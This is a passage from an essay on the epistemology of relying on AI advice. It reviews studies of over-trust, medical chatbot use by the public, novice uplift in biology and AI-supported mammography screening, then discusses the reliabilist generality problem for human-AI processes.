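The ratios can also vary a lot with the situation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) applied similar measures to teams that answered questions with AI help. Wrong advice misled people in 1.7% of cases where they had been right at first, but in more than 10% when AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. A single figure for someone's over-trust therefore averages over easier and harder situations.

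*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory to turn the two switching rates into measures of how well people tell right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice of any kind. Over-trust shows up in the second measure, but a high readiness to accept advice isn't always a fault. In one of the paper's datasets, also about fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people by themselves 51%, so people could have done better by accepting more advice, without getting better at judging it.

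An overall score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people are accepting more right advice or overriding more wrong advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

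Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score from 0 to 1 that compares a person's accuracy with the best and worst possible for someone who accepts the same share of recommendations. The score still depends partly on the quantity of reliance, although they intend it to measure quality separately. With their AI, which is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, someone who accepts recommendations at random scores 0.7 if they accept 30% of them, 0.5 if they accept half, and 0.3 if they accept 70%, even though their judgement is equally useless each time. Someone who accepts everything gets no score, because their best and worst possible results are the same.

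*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues against grading reliance by its outcome. Suppose an AI predicts that two borrowers with identical loan applications will both repay, but only one does. Judged by outcome, accepting the prediction was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although the lender had the same reasons both times. Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if the person accepts an AI's recommendation when the AI is expected to outperform them, and rejects it otherwise.

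This is closer to reliabilism, and it changes who counts as over-trusting. Suppose a programmer is right half the time by herself and has no way of spotting the model's mistakes. If the model is right 90% of the time, she does better to accept all its answers than to rely on her own. She over-trusts only if she could have caught some of the errors, or if the task requires more than 90% accuracy and she should have asked someone else or suspended judgement.

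Fok and Weld also show that knowing when to accept an answer isn't enough for good results. In their example, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let two people, Avery and Blake, recognise exactly when it is right. When it is wrong, they classify the image themselves. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%. In our formula, both have an *a* of 1 and a *b* of 0, so the difference between them comes entirely from *h*₀.

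Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, come closest to measuring the loss from over-trust itself. They define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person with two ideal decision-makers. The first has the same information as the person. The second must also follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but chooses the best cases for doing so. The difference between the two ideal results is the loss from relying too much or too little. The difference between the second ideal result and the person's own is the loss from relying in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

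Suppose a programmer and a model disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions, so that exactly one of them is right each time. The model is right on 90% of the 60 familiar questions and 40% of the 40 unusual ones. The programmer would do best to follow the model on the familiar questions and her own judgment on the unusual ones, which would give 78 right answers. Instead, she follows the model on 80 questions chosen at random and gets 62 right on average. If she had followed it on all 60 familiar questions and 20 of the unusual ones, she would have got 74. Relying on the model too often accounts for four of her 16 lost answers, and relying on it in the wrong cases accounts for the other 12. If she followed it every time, she would get 70, and over-reliance would account for all eight lost answers.

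Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers hadn't improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this hurt their results very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Their main estimate probably exaggerates how well anyone could have chosen, because they score their ideal decision-maker on the same data it learns from, but a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions. Trusting the AI less would probably have helped these people little unless they had also become better at spotting its mistakes.

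## What experiments show about models and the people using them

Researchers have to measure model reliability and joint reliability on the same cases to find out how far they differ. They can give the cases directly to the model, to people who use the model, and to people who work without it. The difference between the first two results is the gap, and comparing the second with the third shows whether people did better with the model. Users don't necessarily cause the gap, because a model may also do worse when an ordinary person is asking the questions.

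### Chatbots and medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, made all three comparisons. Between August and October 2024, they asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms described in a medical scenario, such as a sudden, very severe headache on a night out. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

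The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave each model the full text of every scenario 60 times and asked it the same two questions.

By themselves, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The models chose the best course of action 56.3% of the time, and people using them less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing a course of action and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

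The models alone did better than the people using them by about 60 percentage points at identifying what was wrong and by about 12 at deciding what to do. The second gap was smaller partly because the models weren't very good at deciding what to do, so their users had less room to do worse. Llama 3 was right only 48.8% of the time on that question, and its lead over the people using it could have been due to chance.

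Exam scores didn't predict these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered the matching scenario correctly.

The conversations show where the information was lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
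|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Many conversations went wrong before the model had mentioned any relevant condition. Even when it did mention one, participants left it out of their final answers about half the time or more.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with correct suggestions and added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In another, a model recommended calling the Australian emergency number.

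Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Over-trust doesn't explain this result, because the scoring didn't penalise wrong conditions. A participant who copied out everything the model mentioned would have named a relevant condition about 69% of the time, twice as often as participants did.

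### Whether the users caused the gap

Patients also leave out symptoms when they see doctors, so doctors ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) therefore treats the result as the model's failure to take a medical history, which is normally the doctor's job. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients by Hampton and colleagues. After doctors read the referral letter and took a history, their diagnosis matched the final one in 66 cases. A test that gives the model a complete description of the case skips this stage. On this view, a model that doesn't ask where the pain is has done part of its job badly, and a better test of the model alone would have uncovered the problem.

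Two conversations with GPT-4o show how hard it can be to tell whether the user or the model is at fault. Both participants reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario were symptoms of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only one participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The other could have mentioned it, the model could have asked, and the three symptoms they both reported might have been enough to justify emergency care anyway.

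Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. It played a patient with no medical knowledge, who consulted one of the three models and then answered the two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real participants but still 34 percentage points below the models' score when given the full scenario. Splitting the task between a patient and an adviser therefore seems to lose a lot of information even when both are language models. The simulation is weak evidence about people, though, because simulated patients and real participants did poorly on different scenarios.

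Models may also become less reliable over a long conversation. *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a range of smaller models on medical questions over several turns. Almost all of them made unjustified changes to their answers at least 10% of the time, and the average was 30–40%, depending on the set of questions. A user may therefore end up with a wrong answer just by continuing the conversation, without having made a mistake.

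Everyday language seems to matter less than missing symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style and patient-style versions of 17 scenarios in which a model had to judge how urgently someone needed care. GPT-5.2 was right 64.1% of the time with the exam-style versions and 68.2% with the patient-style ones. If this holds more generally, missing symptoms did more harm in Bean and colleagues' experiment than the participants' wording.

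Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so answers that listed more conditions had more chances to match. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had an advantage even if its judgement was no better.

### Controlling the model's mistakes

Researchers can isolate the user's contribution to reliability by controlling when the model is wrong. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes more thought. Of these, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and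 the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

Participants consulted the model on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the model solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Because right and wrong answers were assigned to the puzzles at random, the difference of almost 40 points must come from the model's answers.

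If we average the two figures, people with the model solved about 51% of the puzzles, about five points more than people working alone, even though the model was wrong half the time. But they were less well calibrated, because their average confidence was about 12 points higher (77.0% compared with 65.3%). People who happened to get more wrong answers from the model weren't significantly less confident than the others.

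Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender", but say that deferring to a system with a better record can be sensible. Their participants had no warning that the model was rigged, and many probably expected it to be good at short puzzles. Participants also showed some judgement, overriding 20.2% of its wrong answers and only 7.3% of its right ones.

Whether that is too trusting depends on the model. If people responded the same way to 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, they would reject about 66 right answers and only 20 wrong ones, so they would do better to accept everything. An experiment with rigged answers is therefore good evidence of how people respond to mistakes, but it can't show how much accuracy they lose in ordinary use by accepting answers this way. That also depends on how often the model is wrong and on whether its natural mistakes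 are as tempting to accept as the ones the researchers chose.

People using the same model also differed a lot. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### Better than people alone, worse than the model

In many other experiments, people with a model do better than people without one but not as well as the model alone. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as evidence that human-AI teams can outperform humans alone, but that researchers still struggle to design teams that also outperform the AI.

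The gap between an AI working alone and people working with it can be small. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic problems with a customised version of GPT. The clinician and the AI each made an assessment, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% on average when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the pairs could have been due to chance. The procedure may have helped by showing clinicians both opinions.

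In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with access to language models found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without access. On one case, about a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with models were right and none of the others were. Medical students are probably better than the general public at knowing which symptoms to mention and judging whether a suggested disease fits the case. That may be why they gained so much when Bean and colleagues' participants gained nothing, though the tasks and models also differed.

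*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) studied people who knew little biology. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks under one of these two conditions. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks, and those with models could use several from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

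Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and experts without them 22.2%.

Yet the models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, experts 32.5% and the models alone 49.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the novices, because it often uses the model that turned out to be best, which they couldn't have known in advance. Still, the novices seem to have relied on the models too little. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

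The novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, scoring 27.8% against the best model's 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful for open-ended questions. But the researchers stopped collecting data on this exam early because a few participants had found its questions online, so the novices' lead may have come partly from material found there.

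The same people could rely on the models too little and still be overconfident in their final answers. When novices said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%. A researcher who looked only at confidence would have advised model users to be more sceptical, which might have led them to reject more of the models' correct answers.

### When the task needs hands

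The models helped novices much less in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks, such as keeping human cells alive. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

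The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), and five without (6.6%). More people succeeded at growing cells with models (68.8%) than without (55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a useful effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

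There are two possible explanations for why models with strong benchmark scores helped novices so little. The benchmarks use questions written by experts, which may make models look more useful to novices than they are, or the novices may not have known how to get good answers. Some evidence points to the models, which often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so more use alone wouldn't have closed the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

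A chatbot can't grow cells, so researchers can't compare its success rate with the novices' on the same task. The model succeeds if it gives a correct instruction, but the participant also has to carry out that instruction without contaminating the dish. To separate errors in the advice from mistakes in carrying it out, researchers could add a group of novices who follow instructions that an expert has already checked.

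### Trials of whole workflows

Hospitals often want to know whether a new way of working is better than the old one, and may not need to know how good the AI is alone. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind in Sweden. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022. For 52,872 of them, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard. For the other 53,043, an AI system was used to determine whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram, and to help the radiologists look for cancers. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the system as Transpara version 1.7.0,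 which is a specialised image reader rather than a chatbot.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups according to epocrates, so the extra detections didn't come with more false alarms. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screenings with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

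These rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and that doctors diagnosed about 82 and 93 more, respectively, between screenings. Most of the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore came from finding about 80 more cancers at screening, and only a little from the roughly 11 fewer diagnosed later. Some of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms for years. But ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that, with AI, a smaller share of the cancers diagnosed later were of the most dangerous kinds, which suggests that at least some of the early detections mattered.

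Because women were randomly assigned to each kind of screening, we can attribute the difference in detection to the new workflow, but we can't tell how much each part contributed. The AI may have been good at choosing which mammograms needed two readers, or it may have marked cancers that radiologists would have missed. Radiologists may also have looked more carefully at mammograms the AI rated high-risk. A trial could separate these effects with additional groups, such as one in which the AI chooses the number of readers but doesn't mark the images, and one in which it reads the images alone.

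A screening programme can choose between these two workflows without knowing which part helped. It would need that information if the developer updated the software, or if the programme wanted to save money by dropping the second radiologist altogether.

The average result may also hide differences between radiologists. In older mammography studies, Alberdi, Povyakalo and Strigini found that computer prompts helped some readers and hindered others. The same could have happened in Sweden, and the overall detection rate would still have risen if the gains exceeded the losses.

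A workflow trial that finds no difference is even harder to explain. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. About half of them had a language model built into their electronic medical records. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but plausible values ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

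The model's advice may have been poor, the officers may have ignored good advice, or they may already have been making the right decisions. About 98% of patients in both groups did well, so many would presumably have recovered even after a mistake. The trial is useful evidence about patients' health but a weak test of how often the officer and the model together reached the right judgement.

### Whether stronger models close the gap

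The language models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much better, so some of the results are probably out of date. Newer models should make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and developers can train them to ask patients about missing symptoms. It is less clear that a better model would help people choose among its suggestions or notice when it is wrong. Bean and colleagues say they don't know whether better models will improve users' results or only widen the gap between how models perform alone and how people perform with them.

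One way to test this is to give old questions to new models. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) took conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, respond to the same users' messages. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the failures, including its own, and the types were distributed quite similarly across the four models. Because the users' messages were fixed, any change must come from the models, but the method can't show how people would have reacted to the new answers or whether they now ask better questions.

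Records of real use make models hard to compare because the users' questions change along with the models. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) compared 14,420 health conversations from India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan by ChatGPT version. The share rated high-risk was higher for GPT-5.1 than for GPT-3.5 in all four countries, rising from 10.9% to 28.9% in India and from 6.2% to 34.6% in Brazil.

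This could mean that the newer models gave more dangerous advice, or that people had come to trust ChatGPT with more serious problems. Among the 240 people who asked health questions of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, 19.0% of conversations with GPT-5 were rated high-risk, compared with 27.8% of those with GPT-5.1. This comparison rules out differences between the people who use each version, but not changes in what the same person asks about.

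The most direct test is Merali's (2025) experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did realistic tasks from their professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a contract. Merali randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Experienced professionals graded the work out of seven.

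Access to any of the models raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91. The work that models produced alone improved steadily with the computing power used to train them, but people did no better with stronger models than with weaker ones. The gap between models' work alone and people's assisted work widened as the models improved, and Merali concludes that users limit what the best models can achieve in practice.

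Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8%. Merali paid participants $15 for each acceptable piece of work and another $15 if it got a grade of at least five, with nothing extra for a six or a seven. Someone who expected to reach a five, or had given up on reaching it, had no financial reason to improve the work further. Some participants may therefore have used a better model to finish sooner instead of doing better work.

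## Which interaction, with which user

Merali's result, like the others, is an average over many people, and one programmer's success rate with one model may be far from it. To apply reliabilism to the programmer's belief that the bug is on line 47, we have to decide which success rate is hers. This is the generality problem, and it gets harder when the process includes a person.

### One belief, many types

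*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the standard example. Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near the house. Her way of forming this belief belongs to the type "belief formed by sight", which is fairly reliable, and to "recognising a maple by its leaves", which is more reliable. Because the window pane is solid, it also belongs to "identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction", which is generally unreliable.

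Conee and Feldman require a solution to follow a general principle, so that philosophers can't pick whichever type gives the verdict they want. The types it selects should have success rates that fit how justified the beliefs seem. The solution also has to stay reliabilist, so it can't just sort beliefs into those with adequate evidence and those without. They consider the prospects for such a solution "worse than bleak".

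The programmer's acceptance of the fix belongs to at least four types. Suppose that they have the following rates, and that a belief is justified if its process is right at least 85% of the time:

| Type | Rate | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from this model | 90% | Yes |
| This model with programmers | 82% | No |
| This model with this programmer | 94% | Yes |
| This programmer, tired, on this kind of bug | 71% | No |

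The verdict changes at every step, although all four rows describe the same event.

A reliabilist doesn't always have to find the one correct type. Olsson (2011) points out in *The Generality Problem Naturalized* that it is enough if all the candidates are reliable or all are unreliable. This may often be true of a model alone. If it is right about 97% of bugs in general and 95% of bugs in loops, we don't need to choose between the two figures.

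Including a person makes the rates vary more, because the same programmer may be careful in the morning and careless at midnight. It also increases the number of rates to consider. Testers who distinguish four kinds of bug have four rates for the model. If they also distinguish three levels of tiredness and two of time pressure, they have 24 for each programmer.

### What the belief rests on

Juan Comesaña's solution defines the relevant type by the believer's evidence. In the wording Buijsman quotes, the type is "producing a belief that p based on evidence E". When someone simply believes an AI, Buijsman takes the evidence to be the AI's output. The rate is then how often such beliefs are true, which for a programmer who accepts everything is the model's own rate of 90%.

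A more discerning programmer has more evidence, because she knows both the model's answer and that nothing in it looked wrong to her. On the earlier figures for the discerning user, beliefs based on that evidence are true about 96% of the time. Her tiredness matters only if it changes what she notices. The user is therefore part of the process, or a setting of it, only through the evidence she has.

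Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, objects that this ignores how a person gets from the evidence to the belief. Two programmers could have the same error message and the same reply, and one might reason carefully from them while the other jumps to a conclusion. *Solving the Current Generality Problem* objects that Comesaña's types are too specific. If the evidence includes the exact wording of the reply, the type may have only one member, with a success rate of either 0% or 100%.

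### What changes the odds

James Beebe starts with processes that solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, in the same cognitive architecture. Many types meet these conditions, so Beebe narrows them down by statistical relevance. A factor F is relevant in circumstances C if it changes the chance of a true belief:

P(true | C and F) ≠ P(true | C)

The right type of interaction is the broadest one that no relevant factor can divide further. If tired programmers do worse, the type should specify whether the programmer is tired. It should also specify the kind of bug, the version of the model and the amount of detail in the prompt, if they affect the success rate. This proposal treats factors in the user and in the machine the same way, so it treats the user as a collection of factors that change the odds of success.

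The problem is that we never have to stop dividing types into narrower ones. In Lyons's example, someone multiplies by adding, and so gets 8 for 3 × 5. With positive whole numbers, this gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. But the method's success rate rises as we restrict it to smaller numbers, so choosing types by statistical relevance leads us to "adding to find 2 × 2", which is perfectly reliable.

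Dutant and Olsson argue in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that each of Beebe's types ends up, in this way, containing only true beliefs or only false ones. The programmer's belief would then be justified if and only if the bug really is on line 47. We could prevent this by allowing only factors on an agreed list, such as tiredness and programming language, but then we would need a principle for drawing up the list.

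### What people would call it

Olsson looks for the type in ordinary thinking. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues found that people shown a chair tend to call it a "chair", not "furniture" or a "kitchen chair". Middle-level categories are informative without being too numerous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, at least 530 of 540 responses in one study used the same middle-level word.

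People may classify ways of forming beliefs just as consistently. Olsson proposed showing about twenty short scenes to two groups. One group would judge whether each character's belief was justified, and the other would judge whether the character had formed it reliably. If reliabilism matches the ordinary idea of justification, the groups should largely agree. In a later study by Martin Jönsson, people who watched film clips converged on the same verbs for how characters had reached their beliefs, and their estimates of reliability correlated with their judgements about justification.

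It is less clear how people would describe the programmer's process. Buijsman thinks they would very probably say that she believes the diagnosis because the AI says so, which focuses almost entirely on the model. But Olsson also cites evidence that people prefer to describe events on a medium timescale, as "walking to school" rather than "crossing the street" or "getting an education". That might favour "debugging with an AI", which covers the interaction, including her prompt and any checks. Neither description specifies the user, and few people would mention that she was tired.

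Lyons objects that this explains how people judge beliefs, which may have little to do with whether the beliefs are justified. The objection is especially serious for AI, because someone's impression of how reliable it is to "ask an AI" may come from a two-year-old model.

### Algorithms and their settings

Lyons proposes that two episodes belong to the same type if they use exactly the same algorithm with the same parameter values. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. Looking up the answer in a table, adding repeatedly and using the method taught in school are three different algorithms for multiplying two numbers. Parameters are psychological variables, such as attention and mood, that affect processing in a lawlike way.

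This makes the programmer's identity irrelevant. Two programmers who go through the same steps with the same attention use the same type of process. The day of the week is irrelevant too, because no psychological law depends on it. Tiredness is presumably a parameter, much as drunkenness is in Lyons's account. If the tired programmer still traces the loop but makes more slips, she is using the same algorithm with a different parameter value.

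But a parameter can also affect which algorithm someone uses. Lyons notes that mental load can push people from slow, careful procedures to effortless ones. If the programmer is so tired that she stops tracing loops and accepts whatever reads well, she has switched to a different algorithm. On this proposal, her acceptance policy is part of the process, and her tiredness is a parameter that may lead her to change it.

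The kind of bug is not a parameter by itself. Lyons treats recognising a dog and recognising a cat as the same process applied to different content, and finding two kinds of bug may be similar. However, how closely a bug resembles ones the user already knows could be a parameter.

Whether the model belongs to the process is a separate question. Lyons imagines an uncle who believes something he heard on Fox News. The channel is neither part of his algorithm nor a parameter, but his affinity for it is a parameter value if it makes him more inclined to believe what he hears. A process individualist would describe over-trust in the same way. The programmer's faith in a particular company's models would be a parameter value in her own thinking, and the model would be outside that process.

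Yet Lyons leaves open whether processes extend across people, as Goldberg holds. If they do, a full description might have to include the speakers' thinking. Buijsman applies Lyons's scheme to the AI and the user together, and gets one broad type. The AI runs the same program every time, and the user can't see what makes it more or less accurate, so those factors don't change how she thinks. Lyons gives the clearest account of how to describe the user, but that account is compatible with either including or excluding the model.

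### Which uses count towards the rate

After choosing a type, we still have to decide which of its uses to count. Buijsman argues against counting all of them, because most AI systems fail on most possible inputs. In one study, image-recognition software identified vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of possible poses, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. If every possible picture counted, nobody could have a justified belief based on such software, even about an ordinary bus.

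Buijsman suggests two restrictions on which cases count. They must involve beliefs with similar content, including cases in which the system should have produced such a belief but didn't, and their inputs must differ from the actual one only in modest and plausible ways. The success also mustn't be accidental, and the range of cases has to be reasonably large. Otherwise, adding would again count as a reliable way to multiply 2 by 2.

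Buijsman gives the example of software that classified people's gender from photographs of their faces. It was correct about 99% of the time for white men, but only 65.3% of the time for the group it classified least accurately. Buijsman concludes that a user can plausibly be justified in believing its results about white men, but not its results about everyone. By the same reasoning, the programmer's rate should come from diagnoses of off-by-one errors in similar loops, including errors the model overlooked.

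Buijsman's user believes everything the AI outputs, so the cases differ only in the AI's inputs. For a joint process, we would also have to say which users are similar. Buijsman cites a measure of distance between inputs that we could try to extend to people. It takes the difference in each feature, divides it by how much that feature typically varies, and adds up the results.

Suppose our programmer has five years' experience and has been awake for 16 hours. Anna has 15 years' experience and has also been awake for 16 hours, while Ben has four years' experience and has been awake for six hours. If experience typically varies by five years and time awake by four hours, Anna's distance from our programmer is 10/5 + 0, or 2, and Ben's is 1/5 + 10/4, or 2.7, so Anna is closer. If we leave out time awake, Ben is closer, at 0.2 to Anna's 2. The formula doesn't determine which features to include,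 so the generality problem remains, as a problem about how to measure similarity.

### Interchangeable users

Ferrario and colleagues stipulate that the task, AI system and protocol stay the same, while the user can be any qualified person. This suits a patient who can't choose which doctor reads the scan. It also gives researchers far more cases for each type of process, since they can combine results from all qualified users.

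An accuracy figure that combines all users can hide large differences between them. Suppose that ten doctors use the same system under the same protocol and see equal numbers of patients. Eight of them are right 95% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, so the interaction is right 90% of the time overall. If 90% is enough, every patient is equally justified in believing the result, including the one in five whose doctor is right only 70% of the time.

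Ferrario and colleagues want error rates broken down by patient group, and hospitals could do the same for doctors. They could also tighten the definition of "qualified", for example by requiring a test that the two weaker doctors would fail, which would raise the rate to 95%. But if the requirements become strict enough, only one doctor will meet them, and the type will then describe an individual.

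Their own example of Jack, the student who checks a language model's mathematics, suggests this. Jack's classmate Lloyd has forgotten his homework and asks Jack for help. Ferrario and colleagues think Lloyd has some reason to accept the answers, because Jack has a good record of working with the model. They don't base this on how well mathematics students in general do with it.

### How many cases it takes

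Anyone who wants a rate for an individual has to collect enough cases. The usual formula for the number needed is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

Here *p* is the expected success rate, *E* is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. If *p* is near 90% and *E* is three percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384. Someone also has to check each result independently, because the programmer's own opinion that she was right isn't enough.

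For a model alone, 384 cases is a small benchmark. A programmer who asks for five diagnoses per working day will take about 15 weeks to produce that many. If she faces this kind of bug while tired only once a week, collecting 384 such cases will take more than seven years. Covering all 24 types described earlier would require over 9,000 cases from her. With only 40 cases, the margin of error is about nine points, so if the measured rate is 90%, the true rate could be anywhere from 81% to 99%.

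The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. A single mistake about how a software library works may cause the model to get ten related bugs wrong. A standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of cases in each related group and ρ is the correlation between them. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the programmer needs about 1,075 cases instead of 384.

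The user's errors may also depend on the model's, so testing the two separately and combining the results won't work. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time, and a programmer misses 10% of the errors that testers plant in its answers. If she missed the model's own errors at the same rate, 1% of all its answers would be wrong without her noticing. But the bugs that mislead the model may also mislead her. If she misses half of the model's own errors, the figure is 5%.

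Statisticians can reduce the number of cases they need by estimating her rate partly from the records of similar programmers. But they have to decide who is similar, and the comparison of Anna and Ben showed how much can depend on that decision.

It also matters what the rate measures. Palermos (2023), in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, shows that "mostly true beliefs" can mean at least four things, which call for different measurements. An art collector who wants to buy one original Picasso needs precision, which means that she is right when she judges a painting to be genuine. If she wants to buy every original Picasso, she also needs recall, which means that she recognises most of the genuine ones.

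The security tool from the discussion of base rates has a recall of 90% but a precision of only 32%, and when it raises no alarm, it is right 99.4% of the time. Measuring recall also takes far more work, because only 5% of the changes were vulnerable. A set of 384 changes would include about 19 vulnerable ones, and someone would have to check about 7,680 changes to find 384 vulnerable ones.

### Rates that change over time

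By the time a programmer has produced 384 cases, she may have changed and the developer may have replaced the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general version of this difficulty, which Matthew Frise calls the temporality problem. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so believing the forecast is a more reliable process now. Reliabilists have to say whether a belief's justification depends on the process's reliability today, over the whole past or over some period around the present.

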